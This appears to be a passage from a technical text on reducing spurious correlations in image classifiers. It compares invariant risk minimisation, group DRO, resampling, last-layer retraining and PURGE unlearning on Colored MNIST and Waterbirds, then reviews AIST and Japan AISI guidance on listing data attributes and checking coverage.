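Once developers know which variation misleads a model, they can train the model to rely on it less. Researchers usually compare ways of doing this on data sets in which they have planted a spurious correlation, so that they know how strong it is and can remove or reverse it in the test images. Two such data sets from 2019, Colored MNIST (handwritten digits) and Waterbirds (photographs), became standard.

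### Colored MNIST and training on several environments

In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues built Colored MNIST from the MNIST digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a random quarter of the labels. Even perfect digit recognition therefore gets only 75% of the labels right. They then coloured each digit red or green so that the colour matched the label in 80% of the images in one training set, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test set. In the version that *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes, each training set has 30,000 images and the test set has 10,000.

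A rule that uses only the colour is right for 85% of the training images and 10% of the test images. Plain training, which minimises the average loss, came close to this rule:

| Method | Accuracy, training sets | Accuracy, test set |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Plain training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Invariant risk minimisation does not need a record of each digit's colour. It needs to know which training set, or environment, each image came from, and it penalises a model if the best way to use the model's output differs between environments. Suppose a model follows the colour and is always 85% confident. It is too cautious in the environment where the colour is right 90% of the time and too confident in the other, so rescaling its output would lower the loss in both. A model that follows the digit's shape with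 75% confidence needs no rescaling in either. The penalty for environment $e$ is

$$\left\|\nabla_{w}\,R^{e}(w\cdot\Phi)\,\big|_{w=1}\right\|^{2}$$

where $\Phi$ is the model's output, $w$ a number that multiplies it and $R^e$ the average loss in the environment. It measures how quickly the loss would change if someone began to rescale the output. If the colour were equally reliable in both training sets, the penalty could not tell colour from shape.

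Later tests were less favourable. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) ran the original code on another set of coloured digits and found that it did no better than plain training, while a model trained on grey images worked perfectly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports failures on variants of Colored MNIST, most clearly when colour was the reliable attribute and the digit was not. If developers already know that colour is the problem, converting the images to grey is simpler and more effective, but backgrounds are harder to remove.

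### How Waterbirds is made up

For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues counted seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. The water backgrounds show oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo and broadleaf forests. For each kind of bird, the background fits in 95% of the training images:

| Group | Training images |
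|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 |
| Landbird on water | 184 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 |

In the test and validation sets, unlike the training set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. Developers use the validation images to choose settings such as the length of training. But Sagawa and colleagues weight the groups by their shares of the training set when they calculate average accuracy, so waterbirds on land count for only 1.2% of the average.

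The main Waterbirds results for the four methods below come from a ResNet-50 that had already been through training on ImageNet.

### Changing the background at random

The most direct remedy is to break the link between background and label in the training images. A program cuts out each bird along its outline, picks a background at random without regard to the label, and pastes the bird onto it. Developers can do this once before training or pick a new background every time the network receives the image, and the rest of the training stays the same.

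Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, replaced the backgrounds of just enough randomly chosen training images to make the background useless for predicting the bird. Going by the group sizes, that takes about 2,160 of the 4,795 images. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 91.9%. When they instead removed the 240 images in which bird and background did not match, it fell to 38.4%, so even a few exceptions in the training set help considerably.

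This method needs a program that can change the variation without changing the object. Such a program is easy to write for the colour of a digit, and possible for a background if someone has outlined the object. It is much harder to write for the differences between X-rays from two hospitals, which affect most regions of the image.

### Balancing the groups by resampling

Developers who can't edit the images but know each image's group can change how often the network is trained on each group. In ordinary training, every image is equally likely to be picked, so a batch of 128 contains an average of about 1.5 waterbirds on land. In balanced training, the program picks one of the four groups at random and then an image from that group, which raises the average to 32. Each image of a waterbird on land is then used about 62 times as often as each image of a landbird on land.

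With this method, Sagawa and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 88.0%, while average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 95.1%.

Another way to balance the groups is to discard images until all groups are the same size, which leaves only 224 images in Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% for this approach, which Idrissi and colleagues had studied in 2021. So few images were probably enough because the model had already been trained on ImageNet.

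### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Balancing fixes the weight of each group in advance, although some groups are harder to learn than others. Sagawa and colleagues let the weights depend on how well the network is doing on each group, a method they call group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). Plain training minimises the average loss over all images, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. Group DRO instead minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

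$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g\in G}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

Always training on the worst group alone would make the process unstable. The program therefore gives each group a share, which determines how much its images change the network, and adjusts the shares gradually. It multiplies each group's share by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where $L_g$ is the group's current loss and $\eta$ is a step size, and then rescales the shares so that they add up to one. For example, if four groups start with 25% each and have losses of 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 1.5, a step size of 1, which is large, changes their shares to about 13%, 20%, 14% and 53%.

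Changing the objective was not enough. With the usual settings, the network learned to classify every training image correctly, which left hardly any loss in any group for the method to act on. On the celebrity portraits, where the label is hair colour, group DRO had the same worst-group accuracy as plain training, 41.1%. It became effective when the researchers added strong regularisation, meaning restrictions that stop a network from fitting its training images perfectly. These are the worst-group results on Waterbirds:

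| Setting | Plain training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Only one pass through the training images | 6.7% | 86.0% |

The same restrictions made plain training worse. A network that can't fit every image has to get some wrong, and the average loss is lowest when those images come from the rare groups.

Small groups also tend to show a larger drop from training to test accuracy. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $C$ is a constant. With $C=2$, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land but only 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. In the version with the strong penalty, this adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

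The researchers also tested what happens if developers name the wrong attribute. In the portraits, gender is the irrelevant attribute that correlates with hair colour. They replaced it with whether the person was wearing lipstick and added four distracting attributes, such as glasses and smiling, which gave group DRO 64 groups to handle. Its accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct attribute and 37.8% for plain training. A closely related attribute can therefore provide much of the benefit of the correct one, at least in this case.

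### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a typical image network adds up the features from the earlier layers, with different weights, to produce a score for each label. Kirichenko and colleagues change only this layer:

1. They train the whole network in the usual way, without using group labels.
2. They discard the last layer and keep the rest fixed.
3. They take images that the network has not trained on and select equal numbers from each group. For Waterbirds this gives about 500 images from the validation set.
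4. They fit a new last layer to the features of these images, with a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero.
5. They repeat the fit ten times with different random selections and average the weights.

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Using a balanced selection of the original training images instead gave 90.2% on the worst group and 97.0% on average. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the lower worst-group result to the network having already trained on those images, which makes their features different from those of new images.

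The result implies that the network had already learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight, because retraining the last layer can't add information that the features lack. Another test supports this: the network's worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% on the full pictures to 93.7% when the birds stood on plain grey. The network's score for a picture was also close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and for the background alone. If a gull adds 2 points for "waterbird" and a forest subtracts 3, the total is −1 and the network's answer is "landbird". Reducing the background's weight to a third raises the total to +1, and the answer becomes "waterbird".

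However, many of the useful features came from ImageNet. A network trained on ImageNet but never on Waterbirds reached 88.7% on the worst group with only a new last layer. Retraining the last layer of a network trained from scratch on Waterbirds gave only 53.9%. The portraits are better evidence that a network can learn the right features despite a spurious correlation. On them, retraining the last layer of a network without ImageNet training raised its accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0%, perhaps because the collection has 162,770 training images and Waterbirds has 4,795.

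The result also seems to conflict with the experiments by Shah and colleagues, in which networks ignored the car or truck below a digit. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the experiment with similar stacked images, and their network also had a worst-group accuracy of 0% when the digit always matched the label. When the digit matched in only 95% or 99% of the training images, a new last layer could use the lower half of the image almost as well as a network trained on that half alone. With a perfect match, cars and trucks remained difficult to tell apart. The last-layer method therefore depends on the training data containing some exceptions, or on the relevant feature being fairly easy to learn.

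### Last-layer retraining and ImageNet backgrounds

Kirichenko and colleagues then applied the method to the nine-class background test, using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They fitted three versions of its last layer, one to original photographs, one to objects on random backgrounds and one to a mixture of both. With the version fitted to original photographs, the network was correct for only 86% of the objects on random backgrounds but 92% of those on black, so it had the features for recognising the objects.

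The researchers gave every test picture seven new backgrounds, including a painting and several plain colours, to see how much each version depended on the background. The network's answer stayed the same in 87.5% of cases with the layer fitted to original photographs, 92.4% with the one fitted to random backgrounds and 93.1% with the one fitted to the mixture. The layer fitted to the mixture also kept most of the accuracy on original photographs. Fitting a new layer takes only minutes on a single graphics processor.

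The method was less successful with texture. Retraining the last layer on ImageNet pictures repainted in the style of paintings raised the network's shape share from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those pictures gave 81.4%. A new last layer can only use features the network already has, so retraining it can't fully replace training the whole network on better data.

### The results side by side

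The table gives the Waterbirds results for all four methods. The comparison of random backgrounds covers only the worst group.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Worst group with plain training, same experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random backgrounds | – | 91.9% | 73.8% |
| Balancing by resampling | 95.1% | 88.0% | 63.7% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% | 63.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | 94.2% | 92.9% | 74.9% |

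All four methods greatly reduce the errors on the worst group, and the differences between them are small compared with the improvement over plain training. The results for plain training differ by up to 11 points, so the table can't be used to rank the methods precisely. The methods also use different information. Group DRO and resampling need a group label for every training image. Last-layer retraining needs labels only for the validation images, but it also trains on some of those images.

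The three methods with a known average accuracy all have a lower average than plain training, partly because the average weights groups by their share of the training set, where the background usually fits the object. As in the nine-class background test, the better choice depends on how often the background will fit in use. It also depends on whether errors on rare groups matter more than other errors.

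### Objections from tuned baselines

A new method can look better than it is if its inventors choose its settings more carefully than those of plain training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on Colored MNIST, tested for this in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They used seven image collections, each with data from several sources, and the task was to do well on images from a new source. They found that carefully implemented plain training matched the best methods on all seven. They also argued that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings, because developers have no images from the new source to guide them.

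Settings also matter on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues trained the plain network with eight combinations of settings, and its worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5%. The same networks reached 88.0% to 93.1% after last-layer retraining, so tuning alone does not explain the gain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz studied a harder problem, in which the new source may differ in ways that nobody has named. In Waterbirds, developers know that the background is the problem, and the training set contains examples of every group.

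Idrissi and colleagues argued in 2021 that simple balancing makes complicated methods largely unnecessary. The figures Kirichenko and colleagues compiled mostly support this for images. Discarding images until the groups were equal in size gave worst-group accuracies of 89.1% on Waterbirds and 85.6% on the portraits, against 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. The gap was wider on a collection of sentence pairs, at 68.9% against 77.7%. But balancing, like group DRO, requires someone to name the variation and label the groups.

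The most serious limitation of these methods is their need for group labels. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, virtually all methods use images with group labels to choose their settings, even those that infer groups without labels during training. The Waterbirds dataset makes this choice unusually easy because its validation set is balanced. If that set had the same proportions as the training set, its roughly 1,200 images would include only about 14 waterbirds on land. Classifying one more of those images correctly would raise the measured accuracy on that group by about seven percentage points, so the measurement would be too coarse to choose reliably between similar settings.

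Kirichenko and colleagues reply that developers who have group labels should also use them to improve the model. They cite a 2023 comparison by Yang and colleagues, in which last-layer retraining had the best average result on a set of benchmarks where the irrelevant attributes were unknown. They also mention a 2023 version of the method by Qiu and colleagues that doesn't need a balanced set, because it retrains on held-back images and gives more weight to those with a high loss.

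### Unlearning in large vision-language models

Large vision-language models can answer written questions about a picture, but they sometimes mention an absent object because the picture shows its usual surroundings. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents PURGE, a method intended to remove such associations after training. PURGE divides images into a retain set, on which the model should keep its answers, and a forget set, on which it should stop giving its previous answers.

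The most successful of its three versions starts with a language model, which suggests surroundings that often accompany an object. A detector then looks for them in the images. In an invented example, the object is a surfboard and the suggested surroundings are the sea. The retain set contains surfboards away from the sea, and the forget set contains pictures of the sea without a surfboard. Images with both or neither are left for testing. Further training then minimises

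$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}$$

The first term rewards the answer "yes" when the model is asked about a surfboard in the retain set. The second penalises "yes" in the forget set, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. In the best-performing variant, the penalty depends on the probability of "yes" relative to its probability in the original model. The penalty levels off once the probability of "yes" is very small, which makes the training less likely to damage other abilities.

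As in last-layer retraining, the part of the model that processes the image stays fixed. In all three large models tested, the training adjusts a small set of weights added to the language part. In all but Qwen3.5-9B, it also adjusts the connection between the image and language parts.

On a test set with objects in and out of their usual surroundings, accuracy on the worst group rose in all three models:

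| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 32.0% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 46.3% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.5% | 59.2% |

The test images came from the same constructed collection as the training images, so this result is not strong evidence about other kinds of picture. The models also improved on several independent benchmarks. For one of them, MM-SpuBench, the paper gives accuracies of both 71.9% and 78.3% for what appears to be the same version of LLaVA. Both are well above the original 59.7%, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

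Unlearning could also harm recognition when an object's surroundings help identify it. In the comparison with the higher figure, 464 of 2,400 answers changed from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong. Across the benchmarks examined this way, the new errors mainly involved small, distant, hidden or ambiguous objects, for which context is most useful.

The paper also compares methods on Waterbirds using CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions:

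| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 90.8% | 44.9% |
| Plain training | 93.5% | 54.4% |
| Group DRO | 83.3% | 73.7% |
| PURGE, best version | 90.9% | 79.6% |

PURGE has the highest accuracy on the worst group in this comparison, but its 79.6% is below the 2019 and 2022 results that used a network trained on ImageNet. Group DRO scored 91.4% with that network and 73.7% with CLIP, so the starting model and the details of training can matter more than the choice of method. The comparison doesn't include last-layer retraining.

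PURGE partly automates naming the variations by using a language model to propose the surroundings to look for. It still depends on those proposals and on the detector's accuracy. If the proposals omit the sea, the forget set will not be built around it, and the association between surfboards and the sea may remain.

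## Listing variations before data are collected, 2020 to 2026

Most of the training methods described so far need someone to name the misleading variation. Developers can do this before they collect any data, while they can still arrange to photograph or scan any kinds of image they would otherwise lack. The *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* gives a detailed procedure for doing this. AIST published the first edition in Japanese in June 2020 and the third in August 2022, with an English translation in January 2023. Companies adopt it voluntarily, and it applies to machine learning in general, from self-driving vehicles to sales forecasts.

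AIST gives two reasons for recording an attribute. The first is that a model may fail to separate inputs that require different answers or carry different risks. The second is that it may make spurious distinctions between inputs that require the same answer, based on, for example, background images or character fonts in image recognition.

Developers can find most attributes of the first kind in the product specification and in an analysis of what could go wrong. Spurious distinctions are harder to foresee because they also depend on how the developers process the images and which network they choose. For example, nobody could have predicted the blue padding around the PASCAL aeroplane pictures by thinking about aeroplanes. Developers therefore have to guess roughly how they will build the model before they start. AIST warns that a poor guess can distort the risk analysis, but considers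 guessing unavoidable.

### Eight kinds of attribute

AIST describes eight kinds of attribute to help developers draw up the list. The kinds near the top of the table usually belong on the list, and developers can often leave those at the bottom to the learning process.

| Kind of attribute | Example from AIST | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| It determines the correct answer | Which of the ten digits an image shows | List it |
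| It does not change the answer, but the specification requires the system to handle it | The letter l printed as "l" or "ℓ" | List it |
| It is likely to make errors much more common in use | Weather, night, light from behind the object | List it |
| It does not change the answer, but the model may treat its values as different things internally | Traffic lights mounted horizontally or vertically | No general rule |
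| It makes it hard to specify how to collect data evenly | None given | No general rule |
| People notice it easily, though none of the reasons above applies | Kinds of animal, skin colour | No general rule |
| People cannot describe all its forms, but can collect a fair sample of them | The ways of writing an 8 | Leave it to random sampling |
| A program can easily produce its values | Shifting, rotating or recolouring an image | Generate it by program |

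Where the table has no general rule, the decision depends on how serious an error would be and what the system is for. Developers can also build a trial version to see which differences cause errors.

Nobody can list all the ways of writing an 8. If developers collect 8s from enough randomly chosen people who write as they normally do, the sample will include the common styles without a list, but it may miss rare ones. A random sample of 200 writers has about a 2% chance of missing a style that one writer in 50 uses, and about an 82% chance of missing a style that one in 1,000 uses.

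The sample must also come from the people whose data the system will handle. Even a random sample of Census field workers would not have prepared the character recognition systems of 1992 for the high school students' handwriting.

### Where typeface, handwriting and background belong

Typeface fits several rows of the table. If the specification for a form reader names five typefaces, the system has to handle all five. A typeface with thin strokes that break up in a poor scan raises the risk of errors in use. A network may also learn a 7 with serifs and a 7 without them as two unrelated shapes. The images are easy to generate, since a program can print any digit in any installed typeface.

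Developers should deliberately collect national forms of handwriting, such as those of the digit 1, but can leave the many small differences between one person's 8 and another's to sampling. Telling the two apart takes judgement, because a style that looks like a minor variant in one country may be the normal form in another.

Background is harder still. A customer may require a reader to work on coloured envelopes, and dark envelopes may make errors more likely. Backgrounds can also be difficult to collect evenly, as in the camera-trap study. The last row of the table also applies, because a program can paste objects onto new backgrounds, though the results have the drawbacks of pasted pictures.

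The guideline's examples also overlap. It presents day and night both as a condition that can increase errors and as a difference that a model may represent internally as two kinds of object. The eight kinds therefore work better as prompts for discussion than as categories for sorting attributes. When a variation fits both a row that calls for listing and a row that permits generation by program, the cautious choice is to list it and use the program to fill the gaps.

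### Impossible combinations and rare ones

After listing the attributes, developers go through their combinations and remove those that cannot occur. In AIST's example of snow in Tokyo, they can remove snow in summer but must keep snow in spring if the system has to handle it, even though it is rare and may never appear in the collected data.

Listing variations in advance helps explain gaps in the data. If a combination has no images, either it does not exist or the developers failed to collect it, and without a record nobody can tell which. But developers can cross out a combination by mistake. Someone who had only seen cows in fields might cross out a cow on a beach, and the missing images would then be treated as acceptable.

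### How many combinations to cover

In an invented example, a company wants to read printed digits from labels. Its developers list five attributes: 10 digits, 5 typefaces, 4 backgrounds, 3 kinds of lighting and 2 polarities (dark digits on a light surface, or the reverse). If every combination is possible, the number of combinations is

$$10\times5\times4\times3\times2=1{,}200$$

AIST recommends covering every combination when there are only 10 to 20. With more attributes the number soon reaches thousands or millions, and developers need a weaker rule, which they can borrow from software testing. Pairwise coverage requires every value of each attribute to occur together with every value of each other attribute at least once. The digit reader has these numbers of pairs:

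| | Typeface | Background | Lighting | Polarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Typeface | | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Background | | | 12 | 8 |
| Lighting | | | | 6 |

That makes 211 pairs. Each image contains ten of them, such as "7 in typeface C" and "typeface C in dim light", so the developers can cover every pair with far fewer than 211 combinations. But each image shows only one digit in one typeface, and there are 50 pairs of digit and typeface, so they need at least 50 of the 1,200 combinations.

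Exactly 50 are sufficient. To find a suitable set, number the values of each attribute from 0, and take every digit $d$ in every typeface $t$. Then choose the other three values by the remainder after division by 5, written "mod 5":

$$\text{background}=(d+t)\bmod 5,\quad \text{lighting}=(d+2t)\bmod 5,\quad \text{polarity}=(d+3t)\bmod 5$$

For digit 8 in typeface 4, this gives background 2, lighting 1 and polarity 0. When the remainder doesn't match any value, for instance when it is 4 and the backgrounds only run from 0 to 3, any value will do.

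Pairwise coverage can miss a fault that appears only when three values occur together, such as a 7 in typeface C on a patterned background. The digit, typeface and background alone form 200 triples, and the 50 combinations in the smallest pairwise set can contain at most a quarter of them. Three-way coverage requires every triple, so it needs at least 200 combinations. Each combination needs enough images for training or reliable measurement. With 100 images of each, the developers would need 5,000 for the smallest pairwise set, at least 20,000 for three-way coverage and 120,000 for all combinations.

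Covering every pair of values can take fewer combinations than there are pairs. AIST's *Reference Guide to Machine Learning Quality Management* (2022), which applies the guideline to several fictional systems, describes a camera that inspects metal castings. The guide divides brightness, contrast and exposure into ten ranges each, which gives 30 single values, 300 pairs and 1,000 triples. Each image contains three pairs, so 100 well-chosen combinations could cover all 300.

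If developers cannot find enough images of a rare case even for pairwise coverage, AIST allows them to relax the rule, as long as they record the change and check the missing case when they test the whole system.

### Full coverage with a strong correlation

Coverage requires only that each combination appear at least once. The invented training set of 1s and 7s in two typefaces contains all four combinations, so its pairwise coverage is complete, but a model that used only the typeface would still be right 95% of the time.

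A measure of association reveals the problem. For two attributes with two values each, the phi coefficient compares the four counts in the table:

$$\phi=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of 1s in typefaces A and B, and $c$ and $d$ the numbers of 7s in the same typefaces. A phi of 0 means that the typeface gives no information about the digit, and a phi of 1 or −1 means that it determines the digit completely. For the two-typeface set the result is

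$$\phi=\frac{475\times475-25\times25}{500\times500}=0.9$$

The developers can lower it by discarding images from the two large groups or by collecting more for the two small ones:

| Images in each large group | Images in each small group | Total | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 475 | 25 | 1,000 | 0.9 |
| 225 | 25 | 500 | 0.8 |
| 75 | 25 | 200 | 0.5 |
| 25 | 25 | 100 | 0 |
| 475 | 475 | 1,900 | 0 |

Developers who discard images to lower phi lose most of their data. Phi is still 0.8 after they discard half of the images, and only 100 images are left when it reaches 0. Collecting 900 more images of the rare kinds instead also brings phi to 0, and leaves 19 times as many images to learn from.

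Phi covers only two values per attribute. For the ten digits and five typefaces of the label reader, developers can use Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one:

$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N\,\min(r-1,\,k-1)}}$$

where $N$ is the number of images, $r$ and $k$ are the numbers of values of the two attributes, and $\chi^2$ adds up, over all cells of the table, the squared difference between the actual count and the count expected without any association, divided by the expected count. For a table with two rows and two columns, V equals phi without its sign. Small values also arise by chance. Among 1,000 images with no real association, a phi of 0.03 in either direction would be unremarkable.

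Phi can be 0 even when the groups differ in size. If 80% of the company's labels use typeface A, a training set with 400 images of each digit in typeface A and 100 in typeface B has a phi of 0 and the same mix of typefaces as the labels the reader will process.

Developers may have to include rare but dangerous conditions more often than they occur in use. AIST points out that a dataset in natural proportions would need 100 million images to include 100 examples of a one-in-a-million event. It snows in Tokyo on perhaps one or two days a year, but a self-driving vehicle needs extra pictures of traffic lights in snow because a mistake could be fatal. A shop predicting its sales should not give snow the same extra weight, because its forecasts for ordinary days might become worse.

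### How a small pairwise set can create a shortcut

In the set of 50 combinations for the digit reader, the typeface and background together partly reveal the digit, because the formula derives the background from the digit and the typeface. Someone who knows both can narrow the ten digits down to between two and four, depending on how the developers fill the free places. Either attribute alone reveals almost nothing about the digit, so checking one attribute at a time would not uncover the problem.

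An even smaller example makes the clue perfect. Suppose that a training set contains equal numbers of these four combinations and nothing else:

| Digit | Typeface | Background |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Serif | Plain |
| 1 | Sans serif | Lined |
| 7 | Serif | Lined |
| 7 | Sans serif | Plain |

Every pair of values occurs, and phi is 0 for every pair of attributes, yet typeface and background together determine the digit. Three-way coverage would require all eight combinations, so typeface and background would no longer determine the digit perfectly. If all eight were equally common, they would not help predict it at all. Without three-way coverage, simplicity bias might still lead a network to use the digit's shape, but the network could also fit the data using only typeface and background.

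This weakness is harmless in ordinary software testing, because a program does not learn from its tests. In machine learning, as AIST observes, developers use data to build the product as well as to test it. A minimal pairwise set is a good checklist for what the test images must include. For training images, drawing the combinations at random and then adding any missing pairs is safer.

### Attributes left off the list

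AIST asks developers to check, after collecting the data, that no attribute they considered but decided not to list is seriously uneven within any combination they chose to cover.

Checking the whole collection is not enough, because a variation can be evenly split overall but unevenly split within a class. Suppose the company scans 5,000 labels, 500 for each digit, using two scanners for half the labels each, and the developers left the scanner off the list. If 450 of the 500 images of a 7 come from the second scanner, any mark that this scanner leaves on its images is evidence for a 7.

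The phi coefficient for "7 or not" against the scanner is about 0.27, close to the maximum of 0.33 that is possible when 7s make up a tenth of the images and each scanner supplied half. Developers should look at the counts as well as the coefficient, because 0.27 may look harmless on its own.

How thorough all this work has to be depends on three levels of rigour, each of which adds to the one before:

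| Level | Analysing the task | Choosing combinations | Checking the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Record the main causes of possible poor performance | Cover the major risk factors and their dangerous combinations | Consider where the data come from, and make sure that each case has enough |
| 2 | Analyse and document the risks of the whole system | Use pairwise coverage for especially important risk factors | Estimate how common each value is, and check attributes left off the list |
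| 3 | Study earlier projects, and trace failures back to their causes systematically | Choose pairwise, three-way or stricter coverage according to the risk | Measure coverage within each case, for instance by looking for correlations among unlisted attributes |

The required level rises with the harm that errors could cause and the performance the customer demands. Where fairness matters, AIST raises the required level for checking data coverage by one, because biased data are a major cause of unfair results.

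At Level 2, concentrating on the important attributes brings limited savings. If the label reader's developers cover only the pairs that include the typeface, the number of pairs falls from 211 to 95, but they still need at least 50 combinations because every digit has to appear in every typeface.

### A list for a postal-code reader

The *Reference Guide* also describes a fictional system, trained on MNIST, that reads handwritten postal codes. Its specification excludes printed digits, requires a black ballpoint pen and prohibits ambiguous shapes, such as a 9 with an open loop. For all digits it lists position (four values), size (three), contrast (two), tilt (three) and stroke thickness (three), which make 216 combinations. For the 9 it adds the size of the loop, whether the loop is closed, and the shape and length of the final stroke. Each has two values, so there are 3,456 combinations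 for a 9.

AIST then declares the analysis complete and claims that the list covers every possible real-world image. But the list omits the background, although the customer's initial wishes mention paper of different colours. Converting the images to grey turns some colour differences into differences in contrast, which the list includes, but it would not remove a printed line or a postmark behind a digit. The list also includes a 9 with an open loop, which the specification prohibits. It isn't clear whether the digit reader has to recognise such a 9, reject it or never receive it.

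In the example's check on size, how even the data look depends heavily on where developers draw the boundaries between values. The list defines a small digit as one that fills up to 25% of the image, or 196 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image. Under that definition, roughly 84% of the digits in the test set would count as small. For the check, AIST instead sets the boundaries at 75 and 200 pixels and finds a much more even split of 3,954 small, 4,447 medium and 1,598 large digits.

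The same check includes a measure that divides the range of sizes in the data by the range the developers want to cover. The smallest digit has an area of 5.75 pixels and the largest 500, so the result is

$$\frac{500-5.75}{500-0}\approx0.99$$

Only two of the 10,000 digits determine this score. A test set with one tiny digit, one huge digit and nothing in between would score just as well. Another measure in the *Reference Guide* divides the range into equal sections and counts how many contain at least one example. This would reveal the gap, but a section with a single image would count as much as a section with many.

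The example is rated as a risk of considerable financial damage that people could avoid by monitoring the system. In the third edition of the guideline, published later in 2022, this safety rating requires Level 3. In the postal-code example, by contrast, detailed analysis is planned for only one or two of the possible combinations. This is reasonable for a demonstration, but it suggests that the scheme is laborious to carry out in full, even for those who designed it.

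### How other guidance defines good data

The international standard on data quality for machine learning, ISO/IEC 5259, is more general. Its first part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), appeared internationally in July 2024 and became a European standard in May 2025. It defines data quality as data meeting an organisation's requirements for a specified context. Other parts cover measures, management, the preparation and labelling of training data, governance and visualisation.

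This definition suits many kinds of organisation and rightly makes quality depend on the task. But data can meet it and still lead to a shortcut. If the company's requirements for its label reader don't mention the background, 5,000 sharp, correctly labelled images on a single background may satisfy them. Someone still has to think of the background, and AIST's eight kinds of attribute are meant to help with that.

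The most recent of these documents is Japan AISI's *Data Quality Management Guidebook* (2026), whose current version dates from May 2026. Japan AISI is the government's AI Safety Institute, and it wrote the guidebook with a public agency for information technology. The guidebook refers to the ISO/IEC series and describes a set of characteristics of good data, each with points to check and examples of poor practice. Several of them bear on irrelevant variations:

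| Characteristic | What developers should check | Example of poor practice |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | The categories have suitable shares for the intended use | One age group is over-represented |
| Diversity | The data include varied scenarios | Nobody considered different environments |
| Relevance | The data contain what the task needs and leave out unrelated variables | Unrelated features remain in the data |
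| Representativeness | The data match the conditions in use | Rare but critical conditions are missing |
| Similarity | Few samples are near-duplicates | All measurements come from the same equipment |

Japan AISI notes that balance and representativeness can differ because the real world is not evenly distributed. Snowy days in Tokyo, for example, are rare, so a representative dataset would contain few of them. The warning about measurements from a single piece of equipment would also help developers who collect scans or X-rays.

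However, the two-typeface training set would pass these checks if they were applied to one attribute at a time, because its digits and typefaces are each perfectly balanced.

The advice to leave out unrelated variables is also harder to follow for images than for tables. A photograph's background is not stored in its own column, so it can't be removed the way a bank can delete a column from its customer records.

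The fourth edition of AIST's guideline, *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2023), came out in Japanese in December 2023, and AIST's project page lists the English translation as "to be published". Japan AISI's summary of this edition describes three layers: good data and sound models (internal quality) support properties such as safety and fairness (external quality), which in turn support quality in use. The third edition already had this structure.

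On the same day, the committee behind the guideline issued an annex on recent developments in AI, *機械学習品質マネジメントにおける AIの新潮流への対応* (AIST, 2023). It deals with foundation models, large models that one organisation trains and others build into their own products. To manage quality, product developers need information that only the provider has, such as the nature of the training data. AIST therefore recommends choosing providers who disclose enough information.

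This limits how useful a list can be. If the label company's developers adapt a foundation model, they can make sure their own images contain every digit on every background, but they cannot tell from those images which digits and backgrounds appeared together in the model's original training data. Without the model provider's help, they can only test the finished reader on the combinations they have listed.

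### Whether a list can be complete and whether it helps

AIST acknowledges that no analysis in advance can cover everything. If developers could describe every situation down to the smallest difference, they could write an ordinary program instead of using machine learning. Machine learning is useful because the model learns details that nobody has specified. Developers therefore have to decide which differences to analyse themselves and which to leave to the model.

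Leaving something out by accident is more serious than leaving it out on purpose. According to AIST, a situation missed at this stage is unlikely to come to light while developers collect data, train the model and run ordinary tests. It may first cause a failure in the final test under real conditions, or once people are using the system. AIST says explicitly that the later check on unlisted attributes does not help with attributes nobody thought of. Automated methods can search for some of these, but only once there are data or a trained model to examine.

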